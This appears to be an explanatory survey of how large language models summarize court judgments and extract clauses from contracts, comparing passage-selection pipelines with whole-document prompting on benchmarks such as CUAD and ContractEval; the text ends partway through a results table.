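# Large language models for legal summarization and information extraction: query-based pipelines and their reliability

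## The two tasks, the documents and the models

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Lawyers and legal researchers use these models for two tasks, summarizing long documents such as court decisions and finding particular facts in contracts. Most of the examples researchers use to test the models come from people who did these tasks by hand.

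Summarization condenses a long document into a short one. The UK Supreme Court publishes press summaries of its judgments, and legal experts write summaries called "headnotes" for decisions of the Indian Supreme Court. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the field's sources of reference summaries. In the Indian collection used in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2023), a judgment averages nearly 4,400 words and its headnote about 840. Two competent lawyers would write different headnotes for the same case, and both could be good.

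Information extraction is the narrower task of finding a stated fact or clause and returning it in a set form, such as a date or a quoted passage. For example, if the question is which state's or country's law governs a contract, and the contract says "This Agreement shall be governed by the laws of the State of Delaware", the right answer is that sentence or simply "Delaware". Often the contract has no relevant clause, and the right answer is to say so. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of the questions in one widely used contract test have no matching clause, so a tool that always returns a clause would be wrong on most of them.

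### Why legal documents are hard

The length of legal documents makes them difficult to work with. The commercial contracts in *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) run from a few pages to more than a hundred. For any one type of clause, the passage a lawyer wants makes up about 0.25% of the contract on average.

The passage may also mean something other than it appears to, because contracts define their own terms, usually once and often far from the clauses that use them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names on a list attached to it. Under a separate clause, the distributor has to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model, answered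 wrongly from the reporting clause alone and correctly once it saw the definition. Across 6,529 such questions, the same model was wrong on an estimated 13.2% without the definitions. That figure is rough, because a model drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions, they both supported the key on only 13.

Definitions do not cause problems in every test. In *ContractNLI*, a study of 607 non-disclosure agreements, Koreeda and Manning (2021) expected terms like "Representatives", which may or may not include outside advisers, to cause errors, but their model did no worse on examples with such terms. However, the comparison covered only two questions, and every example with such a term had the more common answer, so a model could score well by favoring that answer.

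Exceptions lowered accuracy. An agreement may forbid the recipient to disclose confidential information to anyone and then add "except its employees", which reverses the answer for employees. The exception can sit pages away from the rule. Koreeda and Manning averaged accuracy over the common and the rare answer to each question. This average fell from .84 to .66 when a nearby exception reversed the rule, and from .85 to .45 when the exception was elsewhere in the document. The rare answers were few, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Cross-references and lists scatter the evidence further. In 81% of the agreements they examined, the evidence for at least one question was in passages that were not next to each other.

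Small differences in wording can also change a document's legal meaning, so a summary can misstate that meaning even if nearly every word is right. For example, a "revocable" license and an "irrevocable" one differ by two letters, but the difference matters a great deal to someone buying the company that holds the license.

### Kinds of summary

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Akter and colleagues add a hybrid type, in which a system extracts the important content and then rewrites it. Copying is attractive in law because it keeps the source's exact wording, but a sentence separated from its exception can mislead as badly as an invented one. Abstractive summaries read better, but rewriting can introduce new errors.

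A query-based summary is defined by its purpose rather than by how it is produced. It condenses only the parts of a document that are relevant to a given question, such as "How can the tenant end this lease?" This brings summarization close to information extraction. A select-then-generate pipeline combines the two tasks. One program selects the relevant passages, and a language model then writes a summary or extracts facts using only those passages.

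### Tokens, instructions and embeddings

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. For the models discussed here, it has to hold the request, the document and the answer together.

A model trained only to continue text is awkward to use, because a question is as likely to prompt more questions as an answer. Instruction tuning deals with this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out OpenAI's method in three steps:

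1. Hired labelers write good responses to a range of requests, and the model trains on these demonstrations.
2. Labelers rank several of the model's outputs for the same request, and a second model learns to predict which output people will prefer.
3. The first model trains further, with the second model's score as its reward.

Labelers preferred the output of a small model tuned in this way to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model used in much of the early legal work, came from the same line of development. With such models, lawyers could ask for a summary or a termination date in plain English without first assembling training examples.

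Tuning also made models fabricate less, but it did not eliminate the problem. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of the tuned models' outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Researchers call such material hallucination, and a summary is faithful if the document supports everything in it. Definitions of hallucination vary, which matters when comparing rates. Ouyang and colleagues counted information absent from the input, while Deroy and colleagues describe hallucination as text that is not true or accurate given the input. If a model adds a correct date from memory, that counts as an error under the first definition but perhaps not under the second.

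Selecting passages calls for another tool, the embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. A program can embed a question and every sentence of a contract, then keep the sentences that score highest against the question.

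Embeddings are appealing because they make comparing sentences faster. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when a model had to process every pair together, but about five seconds with one embedding per sentence.

### How researchers score the output

For extraction the basic scores are precision, the share of returned items that are right, and recall, the share of right items that the tool returns. Suppose a set of contracts contains ten termination clauses, and a tool returns eight passages, six of which are termination clauses. Precision is 6/8, or .75. Recall is 6/10, or .60. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

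F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (.75 × .60) / (.75 + .60) ≈ .67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A tool that returned one correct clause and missed the other nine would have perfect precision but a recall of .10, so its F1 would be only .18.

Studies use different rules for counting a returned passage as correct. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted a passage if the words it shared with the passage an expert had marked made up at least half of all the words in the two combined. Liu and colleagues required the answer to cover the expert's passage completely. The same output could meet the first rule but fail the stricter second one, so F1 scores from different studies often cannot be compared directly.

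A document has no single correct summary, so the standard automatic scores compare a summary with a human-written one. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of these scores, which count the words, word sequences and word pairs that the two summaries share. The scores take little computation and are repeatable, but they can be high even when a summary gets the outcome of a case wrong, because "the court allowed the appeal" and "the court dismissed the appeal" share four words out of five.

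### CUAD and the models first trained on it

Much of the evidence on contracts comes from the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which Hendrycks and colleagues built with The Atticus Project, a non-profit organization of legal experts. It contains 510 contracts of 25 types, in which annotators marked 13,101 clauses under 41 categories. Some categories cover basic facts, such as the parties, the effective date and the governing law. Others cover clauses that restrict a business or expose it to costs, such as limits on assigning the contract to someone else.

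Law students marked the documents after 70 to 100 hours of training, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Three more annotators verified each mark, and experienced lawyers checked quality. Hendrycks and colleagues valued this labor at over $2 million, which helps explain why so few similar collections exist.

CUAD has limits as a benchmark. Its contracts come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most. *LexGLUE* (2021), a set of legal tests for language models, leaves CUAD out because the annotations seemed to need another look and all models had very low F1 scores. Many of CUAD's 13,000 clauses are also easy. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search that draws on CUAD, drops 2,706 entries shorter than eight words, mostly party names, dates and document titles.

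The first models tried on CUAD were BERT, a language model from 2018, and several of its successors, which mark passages in a text rather than write new text. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned them, which means they continued the models' training on labeled examples of this task. They used four fifths of the contracts for training and the rest for testing. Contracts were too long for these models to process whole, so the researchers used a sliding window to feed them in one stretch at a time. More than 99% of the stretches contained nothing relevant, and a model trained on them without adjustment tended to learn to predict "nothing here" every time. The researchers therefore gave the empty stretches less weight.

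They then set each model to find 80% of the relevant clauses (80% recall) and measured its precision, the share of returned passages that were relevant. BERT's precision was 8.2%. The best model, DeBERTa, reached 44.0%, so a lawyer would read about five irrelevant passages for every four relevant ones. That may still be better than reading the whole contract. At 90% recall, though, DeBERTa's precision fell to 17.8%. More labeled contracts helped a great deal, but most law firms did not have them.

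General models seemed to offer a way around this shortage. Savelka (2023), in *Unlocking Practical Applications in Legal Domain*, gave a version of GPT-3.5 one-sentence definitions of 12 CUAD clause types and asked it to classify clauses by type, with no training on the task. It scored an F1 of .86. RoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned models, reached .95 with all the available training data, but needed several hundred labeled examples to match GPT-3.5. The results varied widely by clause type, from .99 for governing law to .46 for volume restrictions.

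This task was easier than the one Hendrycks and colleagues had set, because Savelka's model received clauses already cut out of the contracts and only had to classify them. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tests, also reduces CUAD to short clauses, with a yes-or-no question about each. Neither setup shows whether a general model can find the relevant clause in a hundred-page contract.

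### The 4,097-token limit

In early 2023, a general model could rarely process a whole legal document at once. Savelka gives the limit for GPT-3.5 as 4,097 tokens, and Deroy and colleagues give 4,096 for the request and the answer combined. Both are about 3,000 words. The average judgment in the Indian collection takes up about 5,800 tokens, not counting the model's answer. The longest contract in the CUAD test set has about 301,000 characters, roughly 18 times the limit.

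Deroy and colleagues handled the problem by splitting each judgment into chunks of at most 1,024 words. A chunk is any stretch of a document that a system scores or reads as one unit. GPT-3.5 summarized each chunk separately, and the researchers joined the summaries in order. They asked the model to shorten every chunk by the same proportion, so a chunk of procedural history got as much room in the summary as a chunk of the court's reasons. They acknowledged this flaw but saw no simple way to tell in advance which chunks mattered more.

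One approach is to select the sentences that bear on a question and give the model only those, as an early GPT-3.5 pipeline for contracts did. Another is to have the model read everything, which became easier as context windows grew. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists 16,385 tokens for a later version, and by 2025 Liu and colleagues were testing only models that could take at least 128,000. Some designers focus more on the output than the input, and allow the model only answers that a lawyer can check, such as a choice from a fixed list or a quotation from the document. Others doubt that any of these approaches saves work, because a lawyer who must check every answer against the contract may end up reading the contract anyway.

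## Selecting the relevant passages before the model writes

The answer to a lawyer's question usually takes up only a few sentences of a contract, so a model with a small context window may not need the rest. *Information Extraction from Lengthy Legal Contracts* (Zin, Nguyen and colleagues, JURIX 2023) presents a method based on this idea. A program first compares the contract with queries written in advance and copies out the relevant sentences. GPT-3.5 then extracts the facts from those sentences alone. Zin and colleagues call the first step query-based summarization, because the copied sentences form an extractive summary of the contract for those queries.

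Neither step needs labeled contracts. The selection is unsupervised, so it does not learn from examples marked by lawyers, and GPT-3.5 already follows written instructions. This was appealing in 2023, when the main alternative was to fine-tune a model on a collection like CUAD, whose annotation was worth $2 million. Zin and colleagues compared their results with those of fine-tuned models and reported state-of-the-art performance. Akter and colleagues list CUAD as the test data and F1 as the score. The comparison suggests that selection can substitute for labeled training data. It leaves open whether selection still helps a model that can read the whole contract, a question that hardly arose with a 4,097-token limit.

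The idea of selecting relevant passages before summarizing them is older than GPT-3.5. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT for Query or Aspect-based Text Summarization*, call it "extract-then-summarize" and contrast it with end-to-end summarization, in which the model receives the original document. They give the example of BART, a 2020 language model that could take only 1,024 tokens.

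### How selection works

Selectors differ in how they score sentences. The steps below describe the general embedding-based method, not Zin and colleagues' own program.

1. A program splits the contract into sentences and numbers them.
2. It computes an embedding of each sentence and of the query.
3. The program scores every sentence by its cosine similarity to the query.
4. It ranks the sentences from the highest score to the lowest.
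5. It takes sentences from the top of the ranking until the token budget is full.
6. It puts the chosen sentences back in the order in which they appear in the contract.
7. It adds the instructions and the question, and sends everything to the language model.

The token budget in step 5 is what remains of the context window after the other contents of the prompt and the answer:

budget = context window − instructions − answer

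Suppose a supply contract has 1,200 sentences of 33 tokens each, or 39,600 tokens, and the model is the version of GPT-3.5 with a context window of 4,097 tokens. The instructions take 600 tokens and the answer may need 500, which leaves 2,997 for the contract. That is enough for 90 sentences, or 7.5% of the contract. If a lawyer asks eight questions in one prompt, there is room for about 11 sentences per question.

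In CUAD, each type of clause takes up 0.25% of a contract on average, and at that rate only three of the 1,200 sentences would be relevant. A selector that picks 11 sentences can therefore include eight irrelevant ones and still pass on all three relevant ones. The best argument for this design is that finding a clause exactly is hard, but the selector only has to put it on a shortlist, and the language model can then discard the irrelevant sentences.

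One of the eight questions might be "How can either party end this agreement early?" The table shows four of the 1,200 sentences, with invented scores.

| Sentence | Text | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Either party may terminate this Agreement on 90 days' notice. | .81 | 1 |
| 213 | Such notice takes effect only if sent by registered mail. | .47 | 11 |
| 640 | On termination, Supplier shall return Customer's materials. | .69 | 4 |
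| 877 | Supplier shall maintain insurance of at least $2 million. | .12 | 930 |

The first three sentences go into the prompt. Restoring their original order matters because "Such notice" in sentence 213 refers to the sentence before it. If the sentences stayed in order of rank, nine others would separate the two, and the model might connect the phrase to the wrong one. Sentence 213 also barely made the list. If it had ranked twelfth, the model would have reported the notice period without its condition, a kind of loss that any selector risks.

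The lawyer could instead send eight prompts, one for each question. Each question would then get all 90 sentences, but the model would have to process eight prompts.

This contract is longer than most but not unusual. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) gives the average length of a CUAD contract as 7,727 words, or roughly 10,300 tokens. The same budget would hold about 29% of a contract that size. Silva and Ren report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Contract Information Extraction* that 88% of CUAD contracts have fewer than 32,000 tokens. Contracts in other fields run longer. *LAW* (2024), which describes a system for custody and fund services contracts, gives an average of about 27,000 tokens, with a standard deviation nearly twice that.

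### Choices within the method

A designer must first decide how large a unit to select. Selecting single sentences uses the budget efficiently but loses the surrounding context. Many systems therefore select longer, overlapping chunks, so that a clause cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. Silva and Ren used 500-token chunks with a 300-token overlap. Preda's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *LLM-Orchestrated Iterative Retrieval for Contract Clause Extraction* (2026), used 4,000-character chunks (about 1,000 tokens) with a 200-character overlap.

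The scoring method also affects which passages are selected. Embeddings can match a plain question to a clause that uses different words, but they can blur exact terms such as party names, section labels and defined terms. Keyword scores are better at matching exact terms but can miss a clause that is worded differently. The usual keyword score is BM25, which rates a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Preda combined embeddings with keyword scores, as did Silva and Ren, who took the three best chunks from each ranking and removed duplicates. That gives the model at most six chunks, or 3,000 tokens, which is almost exactly the budget in the example above.

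Preda merged the rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, a passage that comes in place *r*₁ in one ranking and *r*₂ in the other gets the score

1 / (60 + *r*₁) + 1 / (60 + *r*₂)

A passage ranked fifth on both lists scores .031, while one ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other scores .026, so the formula favors passages that both methods rank highly. Some systems then use a trained model to re-order the shortlist.

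The query can be a sample clause instead of a question. Silva and Ren used sample clauses because a termination clause resembles other termination clauses more than it resembles "How can either party end this agreement early?" For each clause type, they embedded the examples that CUAD's annotators had marked in contracts not used in the test, and used the one most similar, on average, to all the others as the query. For audit rights, this was a long provision letting one party send an independent accountant to inspect the other's books on 30 days' notice. The method needs some labeled clauses, but far fewer than fine-tuning does.

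Contracts often state the same rule several times in nearly the same words, so the selected sentences can repeat each other and waste space. One remedy is maximal marginal relevance, which lowers a sentence's score if it resembles sentences already selected. Akter and colleagues describe a system that used it to summarize legal cases.

Because the selector ranks sentences, it will send the highest-scoring ones to the model even when the contract contains no clause of the kind in question. The prompt must therefore allow the model to answer that there is nothing to report. Silva and Ren told their models to return an empty list in that case.

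### Selecting the argument in court decisions

Someone who wants a summary of a court decision often has no specific question and just wants to know what the court decided and why. For this purpose, Xu and Ashley (2023), in *Argumentative Segmentation Enhancement for Legal Summarization*, built a selector that looks for the parts of a decision that contain legal argument.

Xu and Ashley worked with 1,049 Canadian decisions and their summaries from the Canadian Legal Information Institute. Attorneys, members of legal societies and law students had written the summaries. The decisions averaged 4,382 tokens, slightly more than GPT-3.5 could take, and the longest had 62,785. Annotators had marked the sentences that state an issue before the court, its conclusion, or a reason for that conclusion. Xu and Ashley used 80% of the pairs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

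Their method has four stages:

1. An algorithm called C99 compares all the sentences in a decision with each other, using embeddings, and groups neighboring sentences that are similar into segments.
2. Each segment in the training data counts as argumentative if it contains at least one marked sentence. On average, six of a decision's 65 segments did.
3. LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, learns from these examples to pick out the argumentative segments in new decisions. Its F1 was 80.14%, compared with 78.24% for ordinary BERT.
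4. GPT-3.5 summarizes each selected segment separately, and a program joins the results. The only instruction was "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", placed after the text.

In one decision about a search warrant, a segment explaining why the Crown must protect an informer's identity did not count as argumentative, but the next segment did, because in it the court concluded that the police had given enough information to justify the warrant. The selector therefore learned a fairly narrow definition of argument, which excludes some background that helps explain a ruling.

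Xu and Ashley compared this method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without passage selection. They split decisions that were too long into chunks of 2,500 tokens for GPT-3.5 and up to 7,500 tokens for GPT-4. They also fine-tuned three older models, including T5 and LED, on the training summaries.

| System | Average length of summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no selection | 126 | 40.88 | 18.90 | 37.63 |
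| GPT-4, no selection | 144 | 43.46 | 19.84 | 30.17 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 167 | 45.30 | 22.51 | 42.11 |
| LED, fine-tuned | 393 | 46.14 | 21.84 | 42.99 |
| GPT-3.5 with selection | 205 | 49.42 | 23.98 | 46.07 |
| GPT-3.5 with selection, shortest outputs | 128 | 41.60 | 19.05 | 38.76 |

ROUGE-1 counts the single words two summaries share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest word sequence they have in common. GPT-3.5 with selection scored higher than GPT-4 on all three, and it also beat models trained on this task. The figures for selection and for GPT-4 are the best of 12 settings, but selection also scored higher on average across the 12, with a ROUGE-1 of 45.81 against 41.77.

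Much of this lead may come from length. The human summaries averaged 273 tokens, so a longer summary had more chances to share words with them. Selection produced longer summaries because GPT-3.5 wrote about six short pieces for a typical decision with it and only about two without it. When Xu and Ashley limited each piece to 32 tokens (last row of the table), the summaries were almost the same length as those from GPT-3.5 without selection, and the lead in ROUGE-1 shrank from 8.5 points to 0.7. That comparison probably understates the benefit of selection, because 32 tokens is only about 24 words and many pieces must have stopped mid-sentence. The benefit at equal length probably lies between the two figures.

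One example shows what selection can add. A 15-year-old pleaded guilty to 16 counts of auto theft, and the Crown appealed his sentence of six months in open custody. GPT-4's summary gave the new total of ten months but did not mention the appeal. It also listed uniformity with other offenders' sentences among the factors the court considered, whereas according to the human summary, uniformity deserved little weight. The summary from GPT-3.5 with selection included the original sentence, the success of the appeal, and the rule on uniformity along with an exception to it.

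The same summary contained the sentence "No, it is not possible to equate the two", with nothing to show what "the two" were. Another included "Yes, I agree with Mr. Stobie", as if the model were the judge. A model that summarizes segments one at a time does not have the text the reader has already seen. Xu and Ashley found GPT-4's summaries smoother, but they had only automatic scores and said the method needed systematic human evaluation.

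Xu and Ashley also put the average cost of a summary at $0.19 with selection and GPT-3.5, against $1.31 with GPT-4. These figures are hard to reconcile with the prices they list. At $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, $0.19 would buy 9,500 tokens, more than twice the length of an average decision, yet GPT-3.5 read only selected parts. With GPT-4, an average decision would have cost about $0.14, not $1.31. Selection with the cheaper model must have cost less, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

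Unlike Zin and colleagues' method, this one needed more than 800 annotated decisions to train the selector, and it does not use the reader's question. A lawyer interested in jurisdiction and one interested in damages would therefore get the same summary. That suits a headnote, which has to serve every reader, but it is less useful for someone with a particular problem.

Akter and colleagues describe a system that uses sentences citing a judgment in place of the reader's question. It embeds these sentences and then selects the sentences of the judgment that are closest to them. The points others cite a case for are a reasonable guide to what matters in it.

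### Newer systems for judgments

Researchers kept combining passage selection with language models after context windows had grown. *Combining Extractive and Generative Methods for Legal Summarization* (Soto Parada, Cuevas Alba and Muñoz Almeida, 2025) describes an entry in a competition at the JUST-NLP 2025 workshop to write 500-word summaries of Indian court judgments, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The team first fine-tuned Legal-Pegasus, a small summarization model for legal text, but the 1,200 training examples were too few for it to do well.

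They then used a program called PACSUM to select about 1,000 tokens from each judgment, which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rewrote as a summary. PACSUM scores sentences by how similar they are to the other sentences and by where they appear in the document. It requires no labeled data or query, on the assumption that a sentence resembling many others is central to the text.

The competition ranked entries by the average of ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences. The sentences PACSUM selected scored 19.61 on their own, and rewriting them with Gemini raised the score to 20.17. The entry came seventh. Legal-Pegasus had scored about 17, though on a different set of judgments.

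The small gain from rewriting is understandable, because PACSUM had already done nearly all the selection by removing nine tenths of the judgment. Gemini received 1,000 tokens and had to cut only a third of them, since a 500-word summary takes about 670 tokens. Soto Parada and colleagues concluded that Gemini mostly improved the fluency, and pointed out that it could not recover anything PACSUM had left out.

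They did not report giving Gemini the whole judgments, which would have fit easily in its context window of about a million tokens. Their results therefore show that selection followed by a strong model beats a small fine-tuned model when training data is scarce, but not that selection helped the strong model.

Some evidence suggests that selecting passages first is the wrong order. *A Data Science Approach to Calcutta High Court Judgments* (2025) compares systems that extract sentences and then rewrite them with systems that write a summary first and then extract from it. Writing first gave higher ROUGE precision, recall and F1, possibly because the writing model sees the judgment before any of it is cut. However, the comparison covers one court and uses only automatic scores. *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs* (2026) is another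 attempt to combine the two approaches, based on prompting a model to explore several lines of reasoning. It notes that researchers have done little systematic work on such combinations for legal judgments.

### Letting the model direct the search

In the systems described so far, the language model does not choose which passages it receives. Preda tested a design in which the model wrote its own search queries, read the results and decided whether to search again. It could restrict a search to one contract or follow a cross-reference to another section, and it could make up to 35 searches before answering. The ordinary version ran one search for each question and gave the model the five best chunks.

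The test was harder than most tests on CUAD. Each question named the parties to a contract but not the document, so the system had to find the right contract among 510 before it could find the clause. Preda used 1,000 questions, half of them about clauses that did not exist. An answer counted as correct if the model rightly said the clause was absent, or rightly said it was present and quoted some text in support.

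GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 71.1% of the questions correctly with a single search and 80.0% when it directed its own searches. The text it quoted also matched the words experts had marked more closely, with Preda reporting an F1 of .538, up from .314 with the single search. Much of the weakness of the single search therefore came from the passages it selected rather than from how the model read them.

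The model recognized 86.0% of the clauses that were present, up from 53.6%, but it was right about absent clauses only 74.0% of the time, down from 88.6%. A model that keeps searching is more likely to find something that looks like an answer. Repeated searches also cost more than a single search, which reduces the expected saving from selecting passages.

### Reasons to select when the whole document fits

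Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that Silva and Ren tested, has a context window of 200,000 tokens, and the 39,600-token contract in the earlier example would fill about a fifth of it. Selecting passages is therefore no longer necessary to fit a single contract of ordinary length into the window, and has to be justified on other grounds.

The simplest reason to select passages first is cost, since providers usually charge by the token. In the example, one prompt with eight questions, the instructions and 90 selected sentences uses 3,570 tokens. The same prompt with the whole contract uses 40,200, about 11 times as many. But the size of the saving depends on putting all the questions in one prompt. Eight separate prompts with 90 sentences each total 28,560 tokens, only 29% less than one prompt with the whole contract.

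The saving matters more when there are many contracts. At 7,727 words each, the 510 contracts in CUAD come to about 5.3 million tokens. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Silva and Ren describe as handling up to 2 million tokens, could not process them all at once. To find out which of a company's contracts restrict a sale of the business, a lawyer must either have a model read every contract in turn or use a search to narrow them down. Embeddings help with this search because a program can compute them once and reuse them for every later question.

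Standard clauses look much alike from one contract to the next, so a selector searching a large collection can pick a termination clause from the wrong agreement. Researchers at the *Natural Legal Language Processing Workshop* (2025) proposed a simple remedy called Summary-Augmented Chunking. A model writes a short summary of each document, and a program attaches it to every chunk from that document before the search, so that each chunk carries some information about its source. They found that this greatly reduced selection from the wrong document and improved the precision and recall of the selected text. A general summary worked better than one designed with legal expertise to bring out particular legal details.

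Selection can also make smaller models practical, including ones that run on a law firm's own computers. This matters because sending legal documents to an outside provider raises privacy concerns, as Soto Parada and colleagues point out. Preda ran Gemma4 e4b, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a laptop. With a single search, it was right on 67.6% of the 1,000 questions, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5-mini, and the text it quoted was slightly closer to the experts'. When both models directed their own searches, the quality of the quoted text did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although GPT-5-mini was still better at judging whether a clause was present. The laptop was slow, taking just over two weeks to run both designs on a larger set of 5,427 questions.

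The second reason is that a model may overlook a clause when irrelevant text surrounds it, so giving it less to read could make it more accurate. Silva and Ren tested part of this idea on 100 CUAD contracts of up to 32,000 tokens. They asked each model to extract all 41 types of clause, first from stretches as long as its context window allowed and then from much shorter ones, which were 2,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5,000 for the other two models.

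| Model | Stretches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Long | .89 | .38 | .53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Short | .74 | .50 | .59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Long | .79 | .64 | .71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Short | .74 | .67 | .71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Long | .86 | .69 | .76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short | .74 | .74 | .74 |

All three models found more of the clauses when given shorter stretches of text, but they also returned more irrelevant text. The weakest model gained most. Claude's F1 fell slightly because the loss of precision outweighed the gain in recall. A lawyer who worries more about missing a clause than about reading a few extra passages would still prefer the shorter stretches.

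These results support the argument about focus only indirectly, because the models still read every part of each contract. Shorter stretches of text also gave a model more chances to answer, which could by itself raise recall and lower precision. Silva and Ren also tested true selection on three types of clause. They concluded that it showed potential for long documents, but that the selector's accuracy limited the results.

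An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how much a very good selector could improve summaries. They gave ChatGPT 100 questions about meetings, from a collection whose transcripts averaged 9,070 tokens. In one condition, ChatGPT extracted the relevant content from each half of a transcript and then wrote a summary from the extracts. In the other, it received only the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, which averaged 2,505 tokens. ROUGE-1 was 28.34 in the first condition and 36.83 in the second. The model and the questions were the same in both, so the quality of the selection made a large difference. However, the experiment used meetings and an early version of ChatGPT, and no program selects as well as a person who has already found the answer.

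The last reason to use a selector is that it leaves a record of what the model read, whereas a model that answers from its training gives a lawyer nothing to check. Preda argues that a lawyer can inspect such a record without understanding how the model works. In the example, the 11 sentences behind each answer total about 270 words, which take a minute or two to read.

This advantage depends on selecting small units. Preda's five chunks of 4,000 characters total up to 3,700 words, nearly half the length of an average CUAD contract. Even with a short selection, a lawyer can check only whether the model used the passages correctly, and has to go back to the contract to find out whether the selector missed a clause.

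## Giving the model the whole document

Selecting passages means deciding what matters before the model has read the contract. This is hard because the definition or exception that changes an answer may look nothing like the question. *Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases that similarity scores miss. A clause may refer to a schedule that contains the actual threshold, and a later amendment may override the clause the selector found.

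A model that receives the whole contract has its definitions, schedules and exceptions in the prompt, even if nobody foresaw that they would matter. Hany and colleagues treat whole-document input as the upper limit on what any passage selector could find. Their company, Syntheia, offers an index for selecting passages, so they have no commercial reason to favor the whole-document approach. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025), which proposed Summary-Augmented Chunking, also concedes that chunks lose the overall context that determines what a clause means.

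### From 4,097 tokens to a million

In early 2023 this argument mattered little in practice, because few contracts fit into GPT-3.5's context window. The table compares that window with those of three leading models from the second half of 2026. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page and, for Google's model, a comparison by AI Toolbox (2026).

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Multiple of GPT-3.5's |
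|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4,097 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 244 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 256 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 256 |

GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. The longest contract in the CUAD test set, at roughly 75,000 tokens, would take up 8% of that, and about 90 contracts of average length would fit at once. Google Cloud's *Long context*, a guide for developers, describes selecting passages as a habit from when context windows were small and recommends starting with the full text in the prompt. Google charges by the token, so it has a financial interest in that advice.

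### One prompt for the whole contract

The method has few steps:

1. A program converts the contract to plain text and checks that it fits in the context window along with the instructions and the answer.
2. It adds the instructions, which define each clause type, tell the model to use only the contract, and state what to return if there is no such clause.
3. The model returns a passage or a short answer for each question, or reports that the contract has no such clause.
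4. The program puts the answers in a table for a lawyer to review.

When a model has the whole document, the prompt can ask for things that the model could not supply from a few passages. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) uses a single prompt for all 41 CUAD clause types. The prompt asks for every passage that carries a clause's meaning, including exceptions, notice periods and cross-references, and then tells the model to reread the contract for any it missed.

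The designer still has to choose between one prompt with every question and a separate prompt for each. A single prompt is cheaper because the model processes the contract only once. But Google Cloud says that while its models find a single fact in a long text more than 99% of the time, they are less accurate when they look for many facts together. To find 100 facts with the same accuracy, it suggests sending 100 requests.

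### ContractEval

*ContractEval*, the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, put each question in a separate prompt with the full contract. The model had to copy out the relevant sentences exactly or answer "No related clause". The study used the CUAD test set, which has 4,128 contract-question pairs drawn from 102 contracts. It compared 19 models or versions of models, of which four were proprietary and 15 were open models that a law firm could run on its own computers.

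Liu and colleagues reported F1 and also F2, a similar score that gives recall more weight. Together the two scores determine precision and recall:

recall = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1)

The table gives the results for eight of the models, with precision and recall calculated this way. The last column shows how often a model answered that there was no related clause when the contract had one.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Wrongly answered "no clause" |
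|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | .644 | .59 | .70 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | .641 | .60 | .69 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | .540 | .59 | .49 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | .530 | .74 | .41 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .523 | .45 | .62 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | .497 | .38 | .71 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed (AWQ) | .475 | .73 | .35 | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | .188 | .13 | .31 | 0.0% |

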